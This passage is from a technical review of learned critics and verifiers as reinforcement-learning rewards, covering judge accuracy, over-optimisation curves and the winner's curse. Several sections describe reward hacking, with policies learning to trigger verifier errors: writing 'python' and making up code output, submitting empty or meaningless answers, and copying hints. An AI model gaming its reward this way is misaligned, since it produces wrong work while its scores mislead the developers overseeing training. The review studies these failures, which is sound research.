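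*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a judge trained on other data and then used as a reward on unlabelled questions. The judge is a language model that reads two responses to a question, writes out its reasoning and picks the better one. In training, it received +1 for picking the right response and −1 for picking the wrong one. The training mixture drew on about 420,000 pairs, some reflecting general preferences and others a verifier's verdicts.

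The researchers then used a 32-billion-parameter version of the judge to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on WebInstruct, a broad collection of questions from the web, without using the answers. The policy generated eight responses to each question. The judge compared each response with four others chosen at random, and the Elo system, which rates chess players from their wins and losses, converted the results into rewards. The policy's accuracy rose steadily during training on both GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level questions in 14 disciplines. The main text shows these gains only as curves.

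It is unclear how new the questions were to the judge. Its training pairs included questions from WebInstruct-verified, a related set with checkable answers, and the main text doesn't mention keeping those questions separate from the policy's. The judge was also more than four times the size of the policy, an advantage that a developer training the largest available model wouldn't have.

The judge's accuracy varied a lot between subjects. Given one correct and one incorrect response to the same question, it picked the correct one 94.3% of the time on MATH (competition mathematics), 80.5% on MMLU-Pro and 67.4% on GPQA (graduate-level science). Guessing would score 50%, and these figures are comparable to a within-problem AUC.

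Relative ratings also cause a problem on hard questions. The judge can't score responses as tied, so some earn more than others even when all eight are wrong. A verifier would give all eight the same reward, which would leave the policy unchanged. All eight are wrong more often on harder questions, so training more often rewards one wrong answer for looking better than another.

### Stronger policies make less obvious mistakes

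A policy may also become too strong for its critic to judge reliably. Gupta and Joshi cite a result from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which Qwen2.5-72B was prompted to judge mathematics solutions without reference answers. It rejected 68% of the incorrect solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The study involved no reinforcement learning. It had 15 language models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and then prompted each model to judge responses from all 15.

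A fall of this size would remove most of the training signal. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct responses from either model. It accepts 32% of the weaker model's incorrect responses, so a correct response earns 0.63 more on average than an incorrect one. For the stronger model, it accepts 83% of incorrect responses, and the difference shrinks to 0.12.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to the kind of mistake each model makes. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to notice. A strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its solution reads well but reaches the wrong answer. When they used a separate language model to look for surface-level errors, it found fewer in stronger models' work. Faulty labels could also explain part of the fall. If a strong model is nearly always right, a larger share of its responses marked incorrect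 will be correct ones that the answer key or checker got wrong, and a judge that accepts those is right. Zhou and colleagues used a second check to reduce these errors, but probably didn't remove them all.

The same pattern appeared with nearly all the judges, with a larger open model and with reasoning models. But the comparison is between different models at one point in time, whereas a critic in reinforcement learning has to judge successive versions of the same policy. RFPO's critic also differs from a prompted judge because it was trained on that policy's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite one piece of more direct evidence, a process reward model that lost accuracy as reinforcement learning proceeded. One remedy is to retrain the critic on newly labelled responses, if the labels are available.

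### Hard questions lead to wrongful rejections

In the same study, Gupta and Joshi report a different kind of error on harder questions. Judges rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of questions, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. How often they rejected incorrect responses showed no clear trend with difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues read the judges' written reasoning to find out why. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On harder problems their own answers were more often wrong, and they then rejected correct responses that disagreed with them. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. This weakens the argument that judging transfers better than solving, because a judge that checks an answer by solving the problem can't be much better at judging than at solving. A critic writes no solution of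 its own, so it may fail in other ways, but it also has no reference answer to check against.

Using a stronger judge didn't help much. On mathematics problems that the 15 models solved between 10% and 30% of the time on average, the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on correct and on incorrect responses) levelled off at about 65%, even for judges that were better at solving problems. GPT-4o had little advantage over a model with 7 billion parameters in picking out correct solutions to the hardest problems. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would find many of the same problems easy. Difficulty depends on the judge, though, so similar failures could appear on whatever questions today's models find hard.

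A change of subject can cause a checker to reject correct answers even when it has the reference answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rule-based checkers accepted, on average, 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. A critic trained on such a checker's verdicts would learn from less reliable labels in science than in mathematics, and one trained only on mathematics would have no examples of how scientific answers vary.

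### Why easy test questions can't certify the reward on hard ones

A developer can measure a critic's errors on a labelled test set, but the result applies to questions and responses like those in the set. The table below gives a hypothetical example of a critic tested on questions ranging from easy to hard.

| | Easy test questions | Hard questions, same error rates | Hard questions, worse error rates |
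|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that are correct | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Correct responses accepted | 95% | 95% | 51% |
| Incorrect responses accepted | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Accepted responses that are correct | 96% | 51% | 16% |

The critic's error rates are unchanged in the middle column, but the share of accepted responses that are correct falls from 96% to 51%. The last column uses the prompted judges' 51% acceptance rate on their hardest questions and an assumed rise in false positives. With these rates, five in six rewarded responses are wrong, even though the critic's results on easy questions looked excellent.

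Testing a critic on more easy questions doesn't show how well it judges hard ones. If it accepts none of 300 incorrect responses to easy questions, the developer can be 95% confident that its false positive rate on responses like those is below about 1%. That limit doesn't apply to hard questions, where the critic may rely on cues that no longer work. The labelled questions also aren't a random sample of all questions. People tend to have answers to the ones that are easy or cheap to answer, so the unlabelled questions tend to be harder to judge.

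Developers can get some warning by treating their hardest labelled questions as unlabelled, as Sun and colleagues did. A critic trained on levels 1 and 2 could be tested on level 3, one trained on levels 1 to 3 on level 4, and so on. If the within-problem AUC falls quickly from one level to the next, the critic probably shouldn't supply rewards beyond the last labelled level. A steady AUC is encouraging, but it could still drop on questions too hard for the critic to judge.

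Measuring directly whether the critic's judgement carries over requires answers to a random sample of the hard questions. If experts check 200 responses that the critic accepted and find 160 correct, then about 80% of accepted responses are correct, give or take 5 or 6 percentage points. This takes far less work than labelling every training question, though for open problems even experts may be unable to check the responses. The estimate applies to the policy that wrote those responses, and it goes out of date as training changes what the policy writes.

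## Why optimising a policy against the critic amplifies its errors

If a critic overrates some rare kind of wrong answer, training can make that kind common.

### An example with three kinds of answer

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 30% of the time, is wrong in ordinary ways 69% of the time, and is wrong in some odd way 1% of the time. The critic scores correct answers 0.90, ordinary wrong ones 0.20 and odd wrong ones 0.95. This critic is excellent by the usual measures, because it ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one 69 times out of 70. That is a within-problem AUC of 0.986, compared with 0.837 for RFPO's critic.

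The developer now trains the policy to maximise

average score − β × KL divergence from the starting policy

where a smaller β means a weaker KL penalty and so allows more optimisation. The best possible policy under this objective is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the new probabilities come from multiplying each old probability by its factor, then dividing by the total so that the results add up to 1. The objective can be rewritten as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the trained policy and the policy in this formula, so it is highest when the two match.

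At β = 0.1, the factors are exp(9) ≈ 8,103 for correct answers, exp(2) ≈ 7.4 for ordinary wrong ones and exp(9.5) ≈ 13,360 for odd wrong ones. Multiplying by the old probabilities gives about 2,431, 5 and 134, so correct answers make up 94.6% of the total. The table shows the same calculation for other values of β.

| β | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Odd wrong | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
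| Before training | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.418 | 0 |
| 1 | 45.9% | 52.5% | 1.6% | 0.534 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 94.6% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 0.901 | 1.16 |
| 0.02 | 71.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 0.914 | 1.59 |
| 0.01 | 16.8% | 0% | 83.2% | 0.942 | 3.58 |
| 0.005 | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 0.950 | 4.59 |

At first, the policy can raise its score most easily by dropping ordinary wrong answers, and accuracy climbs to a peak of almost 95%. After that, it can raise the score only by replacing correct answers, which score 0.90, with odd wrong ones, which score 0.95. As β decreases from 0.1 to 0.005, accuracy falls from 95% to 0.1%, but a developer watching only the average score would see a steady improvement of less than 0.05.

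The ratio of odd wrong answers to correct ones starts at 1 to 30 and grows by a factor of exp(0.05 ÷ β). That factor is 1.6 at β = 0.1, 148 at β = 0.01 and about 22,000 at β = 0.005. Because the growth is exponential, rarity gives little protection in this formula. Odd answers that started at one in a million would still overtake the correct ones once β fell below about 0.004. Rarity gives more protection in real training, because a policy learns only from responses it has sampled and might never sample such a rare one.

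The outcome depends on whether the critic scores the odd answers above the correct ones. If it scored the odd answers 0.85 instead of 0.95, they would never dominate, and accuracy would approach 100%. If a cut-off turned every score above 0.5 into 1 and the rest into 0, correct and odd answers would earn the same reward and keep their 30-to-1 ratio, so accuracy would level off at about 97%. However, the formula describes only the end point of perfect optimisation, and ordinary training can change the ratio between two equally rewarded answers along the way.

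### The winner's curse

Choosing the option with the highest estimate tends to select an overestimate. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions where the item is worth the same to every bidder and the winner is usually whoever overestimated it most. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) describes the same problem in systems that learn to predict an outcome and then optimise decisions against the prediction. Even if the model is very accurate on its training data, the chosen decisions can be worth much less than it predicts.

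The effect grows with the number of options and the noise in the estimates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how far the best-scoring of K candidates falls short of its score:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ(K)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. The last factor, κ(K), is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.42 for 8 draws and 2.51 for 100. Suppose eight responses have scores with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half of the variance is real. The top response scores about 0.28 above the average, of which about 0.14 is real and 0.14 is error. With 100 responses, the lead grows to about 0.50 and the error to about 0.25.

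A natural safeguard is to choose with one model and evaluate the choice with another, trained on separate data. This works when the errors are pure noise, because the two models' noise is unrelated, but it can fail when both models have the same bias. A follow-up paper, *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026), simulates the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no method can beat random assignment. The usual model-based evaluation still showed employment gains of around 60%. The paper also constructs cases in which large false gains appear even with an accurate, well-calibrated model and separate data. A bias that is small on the original data can become large once a new policy makes different decisions. By the same logic, agreement from a second critic trained in the same way is weak evidence that the first one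 is right.

An overestimate doesn't necessarily make the policy worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the case in which the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise. If both follow normal distributions, each extra unit of proxy reward raises the expected true reward by

variance of true reward ÷ (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

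When the true reward and the critic's error have equal variances, half of every gain in the critic's score is a gain in true reward. The true reward rises more slowly than the critic's score but never falls, so over-optimisation must have another cause.

One possible cause is extreme errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough, a policy can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward from a few responses while staying almost identical to the starting policy and no better than it. When large errors are rare, as in a normal distribution, and independent of the true reward, relaxing the KL penalty keeps raising the true reward. In most of the paper's tests on two open reward models, extreme scores appeared to be rare, as in this safer case. A bounded reward rules out the case with extreme errors.

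Limiting a critic's scores to between 0 and 1 therefore prevents this failure, but accuracy can still collapse, as in the three-answer example, because the critic's errors can't be independent of correctness. A correct response has a true reward of 1, so the critic can only underrate it, and an incorrect response has a true reward of 0, so the critic can only overrate it.

### Random errors mostly slow learning

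The effect of an error on training depends on whether the policy can learn to cause it. An error is random if its chance depends only on whether the response is correct, and not on anything else about the question or response. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that an incorrect response earns a reward and ρ⁻ the chance that a correct one doesn't. The expected observed reward is then ρ⁺ for an incorrect response and 1 − ρ⁻ for a correct one. A single equation covers both cases:

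E[observed reward | true reward] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × true reward

As Gupta and Joshi explain, subtracting a baseline removes the first term. Write J for 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, and suppose the policy answers a fraction p of its attempts at the question correctly. The average observed reward is ρ⁺ + J × p, and subtracting it leaves

expected advantage = J × (true reward − p)

This is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give, multiplied by J. Random errors therefore shrink the average update but leave its direction unchanged as long as J is positive. At J = 0 the reward carries no information, and below 0 it favours incorrect responses.

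The language-model checker discussed earlier has a J of 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or about 0.50. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the loss of signal depends on how difficult the question is. If this checker's errors are random, the gap in advantage between correct and incorrect responses is 51% of its error-free size on a question that the policy solves half the time. It falls to 31% on a question that the policy solves 10% of the time, because false positives make the rewards vary more.

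In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of GRPO on this basis. In their model, any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect verifier, and errors only affect how long it takes. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. Real training runs end, though, so slower learning can mean lower final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi's survey gives the accuracies at J = 0.3 as 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors. The lower accuracy with false positives also shows that J doesn't fully determine the outcome.

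Models also differ in how much random error they tolerate. In another study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, only about 4 points below its error-free result. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

A frozen critic always gives the same score to the same question and response, so every error depends on something in the text rather than on chance. Some errors may be too scattered for the policy to learn from, and these should act much like noise. An error tied to a phrase, format or style is more dangerous because the policy can learn to trigger it.

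### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to an otherwise perfect verifier, which let them track the true reward throughout training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on arithmetic with long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the test problems, respectively.

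| Error added to the verifier | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of incorrect responses at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct responses at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects responses that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
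| Accepts any response that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Rejecting correct answers because of their format did almost no lasting harm, because the policy stopped using that format and then learned normally. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every response in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and still improved.

False positives tied to a feature were much worse. Once a policy triggers the error every time, all its responses earn the same reward and learning stops. With the 10% tolerance, almost every response was earning a reward by about step 50. Accuracy then levelled off without collapsing, because getting close to the answer still requires most of the right arithmetic.

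The two keywords led to different results because they affected the rest of the response differently. The policy could start a response with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but to use "python", it began writing Python code that it couldn't run and made up the output.

To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They take all the responses that contain the trigger, compute each one's advantage using the perfect verifier, and average the results. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are correct more often than other responses to the same question. They then ran 51 more experiments on OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's responses. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

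| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

When the trigger was "reason step by", a common phrase with a negative conditional advantage, the policy collapsed and learned to repeat its instructions endlessly instead of answering. A less common phrase with a similar conditional advantage faded and did little damage. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with the correct answers and led to a plateau.

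Egashira and colleagues treat frequency and conditional advantage as separate factors, which fits the four cases better than Gupta and Joshi's summary that damage follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. Both factors matter, but their product doesn't rank the outcomes correctly. It is −0.008 for "let me verify", which did little harm, and positive for both phrases that caused a plateau.

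The trigger's frequency probably matters because the benefit of using it shrinks as the policy becomes more accurate. A response with the trigger always earns a reward of 1, while a response without it earns 1 only if it is correct. Adding the trigger therefore raises the expected reward by about 0.8 when the policy is right 20% of the time, but by only 0.1 when it is right 90% of the time. Training can reinforce a common trigger while the benefit is still large, whereas a rare one may not appear often enough until the benefit is small. This explanation fits a further test in which the "python" error occurred only half the time. The policy didn't exploit it, since correct answers were rewarded more reliably.

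A verifier's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. In one test, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, such as those slightly too high. It made strictly fewer errors than the two-sided version but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. The starting policy mattered too. A Qwen model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so that error had no effect.

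These experiments used one simple task and errors planted on purpose, whereas a learned critic is likely to have many overlapping errors, none of them known in advance. The main results did hold for a larger, 32-billion-parameter model, so the problem isn't limited to weak policies.

### When false positives displace correct answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for when false positives, which they call hacks, gain ground on correct answers. Let p be the share of all responses that the verifier accepts and q the hacked share, meaning the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct response, accuracy is p × (1 − q). Suppose p rises from 60% to 70% while q rises from 20% to 40%. The reward has gone up by 10 points, but accuracy has fallen from 48% to 42%. In general, accuracy falls when

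p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the accuracy lost as hacks replace correct answers, and the right side is the accuracy gained as the policy gets more responses accepted.

Whether q rises at all depends on how the model's parameters link different kinds of response. Let G stand for correct responses, H for hacks and N for rejected responses. For each group, s is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that group more likely. Under idealised training, with exact and very small updates, the hacked share grows when

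(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The dot is a product that is positive when two directions broadly agree, and ‖ ‖² is a squared length. Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. They call the second term hack bias. It is never negative, and it grows with q because hacks that are already common contribute more to each update.

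In the simplest case, the policy chooses between one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, with one adjustable number for each. The leakage term is then −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if hacks already make up more than half of accepted responses. If the three-answer example used a cut-off, its odd answers would start at 3% of accepted responses and their share would shrink.

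A neural network has no such safe threshold because the same parameters produce every kind of answer. If correct solutions tend to be longer and more confident than rejected ones, and hacks are longer and more confident still, an update that moves the policy from rejected answers towards correct ones also moves it towards hacks. This effect, called positive leakage, can make the share of hacks grow from a low starting point.

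Moya and colleagues tested the theory on a simple decision problem. Accuracy improved when the initial hacked share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell from the start when it was 50%. They also trained a small language model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each question included a hint in which the last two digits were right and the earlier ones were wrong. Before reinforcement learning, they taught the model to give correct answers and to copy the hint equally often. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct.

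The experiment was set up to make copying attractive, so the size of the collapse isn't typical. The theory assumes that the verifier never changes, which matches a frozen critic, but it also assumes no false negatives, which is unrealistic for a critic. In practice, a developer without true labels can observe only p, not q.

### Errors shared between questions

Leakage can also occur between questions. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this with 64 single-digit multiplication questions and a network small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. Their verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each question. They varied how many questions shared the same accepted wrong answer, from one to all 64, while keeping the number of errors constant.

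Before training, 12.8% of the answers the critic accepted were wrong. When the critic accepted a different wrong answer for each question, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 questions, the share ended at an average of 16.0% across ten runs, ranging from 2% to 56%, and accuracy reached only 84%. At three times the learning rate, having the same wrong answer for every question instead of different ones raised the share by 60 percentage points.

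The difference comes from the baseline. A wrong answer becomes more likely on questions where the verifier accepts it and less likely where the verifier rejects it. All the questions share one network, so each of these changes affects the others. Training on the other questions therefore makes a wrong answer less likely if the verifier accepts it on only one question, but not if the verifier accepts it on all of them. When Li, Pandey and Chen gave each question its own copy of the network, the effect disappeared.

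According to one analysis, a wrong answer tends to spread when the share of questions on which the critic accepts it exceeds the policy's overall pass rate. This share weights each question by how often the policy gives that answer to it and how strongly the questions affect each other. As the pass rate rises during training, an error that spread early can fade. This is only a rough guide, because other effects in the same network were about as large.

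They also compared two repairs to a verifier. One removed a wrong answer shared by all the questions, and the other removed the same number of errors scattered across separate answers. Fixing the shared error led to 98.7% accuracy, compared with 90.9% for fixing the scattered ones, and the gap grew to 38 points at the higher learning rate. The training reward was at least 97% in every case, so it didn't show when accuracy was low.

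This result is especially concerning for learned critics because a single critic scores every question, whereas a gap in one program's tests usually affects only that program. If the critic overrates confident closing sentences, it may reward them on thousands of questions, and few of those questions would train the policy to stop using them. So far the evidence comes from a network with about 100,000 parameters that produces two-digit answers, and nobody knows how strong the effect is in a large language model.

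### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes as optimisation continues. Labels from people are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the true reward. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each proxy.

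They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The policy itself doesn't change, but the selected responses follow a different distribution, with a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from the original. For n = 1,000 this is about 5.9. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed these curves:

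best-of-n: true reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (α − β × log d)

The starting policy has a reward of 0. The constants α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the penalty in the three-answer example. α determines how fast the true reward rises at first, and β determines how fast the gains fade. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula can't be exact for very small d, because its slope grows without limit as d approaches 0.

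Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and found that its predictions held up to n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the true reward peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy didn't exploit the proxy sooner.

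They attribute the β term mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better, which is true only up to some length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than that. Independent noise would lower the initial slope but, as the earlier formula shows, couldn't make the true reward fall.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same gain, so KL divergence doesn't measure optimisation equally across methods, and a distance that is safe for one may not be safe for another. Accuracy in the three-answer example also rises and then falls, but much more abruptly, dropping from 95% to 17% as d goes from 1.1 to 1.9. An average over many questions should be smoother, since the policy will find different errors at different times.

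Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. They used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise online posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. With a weak KL penalty, quality often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted their results well, but so did a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the logarithm in the formula.

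*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) explains the initial rise in Gao and colleagues' curves and adds the effect of data. It assumes that response quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The best of n responses is then about σ × √(2 log n) above average, and selecting it takes a KL divergence of roughly log n. The gain therefore grows with the square root of the KL divergence, as it does in the early part of those curves. Under the paper's assumptions, even perfect information about quality can't beat this rate.

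The information also runs out. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses, so it can't identify a response much better than the best of those. Combining the two limits gives

achievable gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and the KL divergence)

Once the KL divergence passes roughly log M, where M is the number of comparisons, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks a decline. More data raises the limit very slowly, as going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons increases √(log M) by only 22%. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. They used best-of-n sampling and direct reweighting of responses, not reinforcement learning.

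All three studies measured preferences, which have no natural maximum, whereas accuracy can't exceed 100%. A critic trained on right and wrong answers could therefore produce a curve with a different shape, and finding its peak would require true labels.

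## What exploitation looks like in training runs

Researchers planted most of the errors described so far or studied them in very small networks. Several groups have trained policies on ordinary learned scores and measured true accuracy alongside the reward.

### Shorter answers, higher scores

In one early run, Li and colleagues used the critic's raw score at the last token as the reward. Within 100 steps, the policy's responses became 73% shorter. The average score was at first 0.19 higher than the fraction of correct responses, and this gap grew to 0.70. With a gap that large, a batch with an average score of 0.9 would be only 20% correct. Accuracy on held-out competition problems had fallen by 17 points at step 100 and by 32 points at step 230.

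The critic gives shorter responses higher scores, and much of that difference is justified because shorter responses are more often correct. Among 16,384 responses, the shortest tenth had an average score of 0.88 and 92% were correct, compared with 0.13 and 14% for responses that reached the length limit. The rest of the difference is bias, which appears only when comparing responses with the same outcome. As length increased, the average score fell from 0.92 to 0.61 among correct responses and from 0.37 to 0.17 among incorrect ones. Among responses to the same question with the same outcome, the correlation between score and length was −0.43.

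Even a perfectly calibrated critic can have this bias. Suppose a critic scores responses only by length, and 90% of short responses and 15% of long ones are correct. It is calibrated if it gives every short response 0.90 and every long one 0.15, whether or not the answer is correct. These scores stay accurate as long as the policy keeps writing as before. Once they become the reward, the policy can raise its reward by shortening its reasoning, without making its answers more likely to be correct.

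The run used an earlier policy and critic than RFPO's main runs, and a limit of 8,192 tokens instead of 5,120. Li and colleagues measured the correlation on the later policy and critic, so the size of the failed critic's bias is unknown. However, a run that used the raw score with the later pair failed in the same way. In 87 steps, responses became 35% shorter, and accuracy on AIME 2026 (30 problems) fell from 21.2% before training to 17.1%.

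### Training under a very short limit

In another run, Li and colleagues kept the raw score as the reward but cut the response limit to 1,024 tokens, a length at which almost no response finishes. Over 144 steps, the policy's success rate on the training questions rose from 5.5% to 19.3%. On held-out competition problems, where it could write up to 12,288 tokens, its accuracy fell from 49.1% to 39.1%. From the first step, the critic's average score was about 0.4 above the success rate.

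True reward on the training questions rose in this run, so a developer who checked only those questions would have concluded that training was working. The policy probably learned to reach an answer within 1,024 tokens and lost some of the longer reasoning that harder problems need. To catch this kind of damage, a developer has to measure accuracy under the conditions in which people will use the model.

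It isn't clear how much of the loss came from the critic, because Li and colleagues didn't train a comparison policy with a verifier under the same 1,024-token limit. A verifier would also have rewarded only answers that fit within that limit.

### A verifier that became more accurate and then failed

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics questions with known answers. A rule-based program compared the policy's answers with the known ones, and a language model rechecked any the program rejected. The language model could use the known answer, which a critic can't do on unlabelled problems. A response earned the reward if either the program or the model accepted it, so the program couldn't block the model's false positives.

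A model with 1.5 billion parameters was tested on answers that the program had rejected, before and after fine-tuning on about 20,000 judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning raised the model's precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall, the share of correct answers that it accepted, from 0.49 to 0.62.

To track the true reward, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. For about 450 steps, the fine-tuned verifier's rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's. The verifier's rewards then surged while GPT-4o's fell steeply, and the policy's test accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to submit nearly empty answers or long stretches of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted. Nothing similar happened when they used the verifier without fine-tuning.

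The table compares these runs with two others. The first accuracy column gives the average over six mathematics tests. The second gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond after training on general science questions.

| Second opinion from | Precision | Recall | Mathematics | Science | Exploited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (rules only) | – | – | 55.0% | 41.4% | No |
| Untrained 1.5B model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3% | – | No |
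| The same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6% | 35.9% | Yes |
| General-verifier, a fine-tuned 1.5B model | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0% | 45.0% | No |

The mathematics figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show the collapse. In the science run, the fine-tuned verifier's rewards diverged from GPT-4o's after about 200 steps, and the policy ended up no better than the 36.4% it scored before training. A run on a second mathematics collection failed at around step 400.

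These results show that a verifier can improve on a fixed test set and still become a worse reward. They don't show that fine-tuning makes a verifier exploitable. General-verifier is also fine-tuned and was the most accurate of the group, and the policy didn't exploit it. In addition, only the fine-tuned version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model received the original question in its prompt, so the two versions differed in more than fine-tuning.

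Huang and colleagues then tested each verifier directly with 13 kinds of fake answer. Fine-tuning made the verifier more likely to accept nearly empty answers (29.5% of the time, up from 23.6%) but less likely to accept meaningless text (10.6%, down from 20.8%). The policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier with both kinds. The original verifier accepted each kind more than 20% of the time without being exploited, perhaps because the policy never happened to produce them often enough. Direct tests can reveal a weakness, but they don't predict well whether a policy will exploit it during training.

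xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, did well on both tests. It accepted about 1% or less of the main kinds of fake answer, and when it supplied the second opinion in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. A critic also outputs a number without writing anything, which may protect it from some of these tricks, but the raw-score run shows that a policy can exploit a critic in another way.

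### Step scores as the reward

A developer can combine a process reward model's step scores into one reward for the whole response. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one with a verifier and one with the product of the step scores. The copy trained with the verifier finished at 71.11% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the other finished at 31.16%. Gupta and Joshi's survey lists this as a fall from the first score to the second, but the scores come from two separately trained policies and don't show a decline during a single run.

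The gap is still very large, and it also appeared on harder problems (39.8% against 14.2% on MATH-500). But it almost disappeared with a 7-billion-parameter policy (92.33% against 92.00% on GSM8K), possibly because a policy that is usually right has less to gain from an exploit.

A weaker scorer turned out to be a safer reward when Agrawal and colleagues replaced the step scorer with the older Math-Shepherd. The small policy then reached 36.2% on MATH-500 instead of 14.2%.

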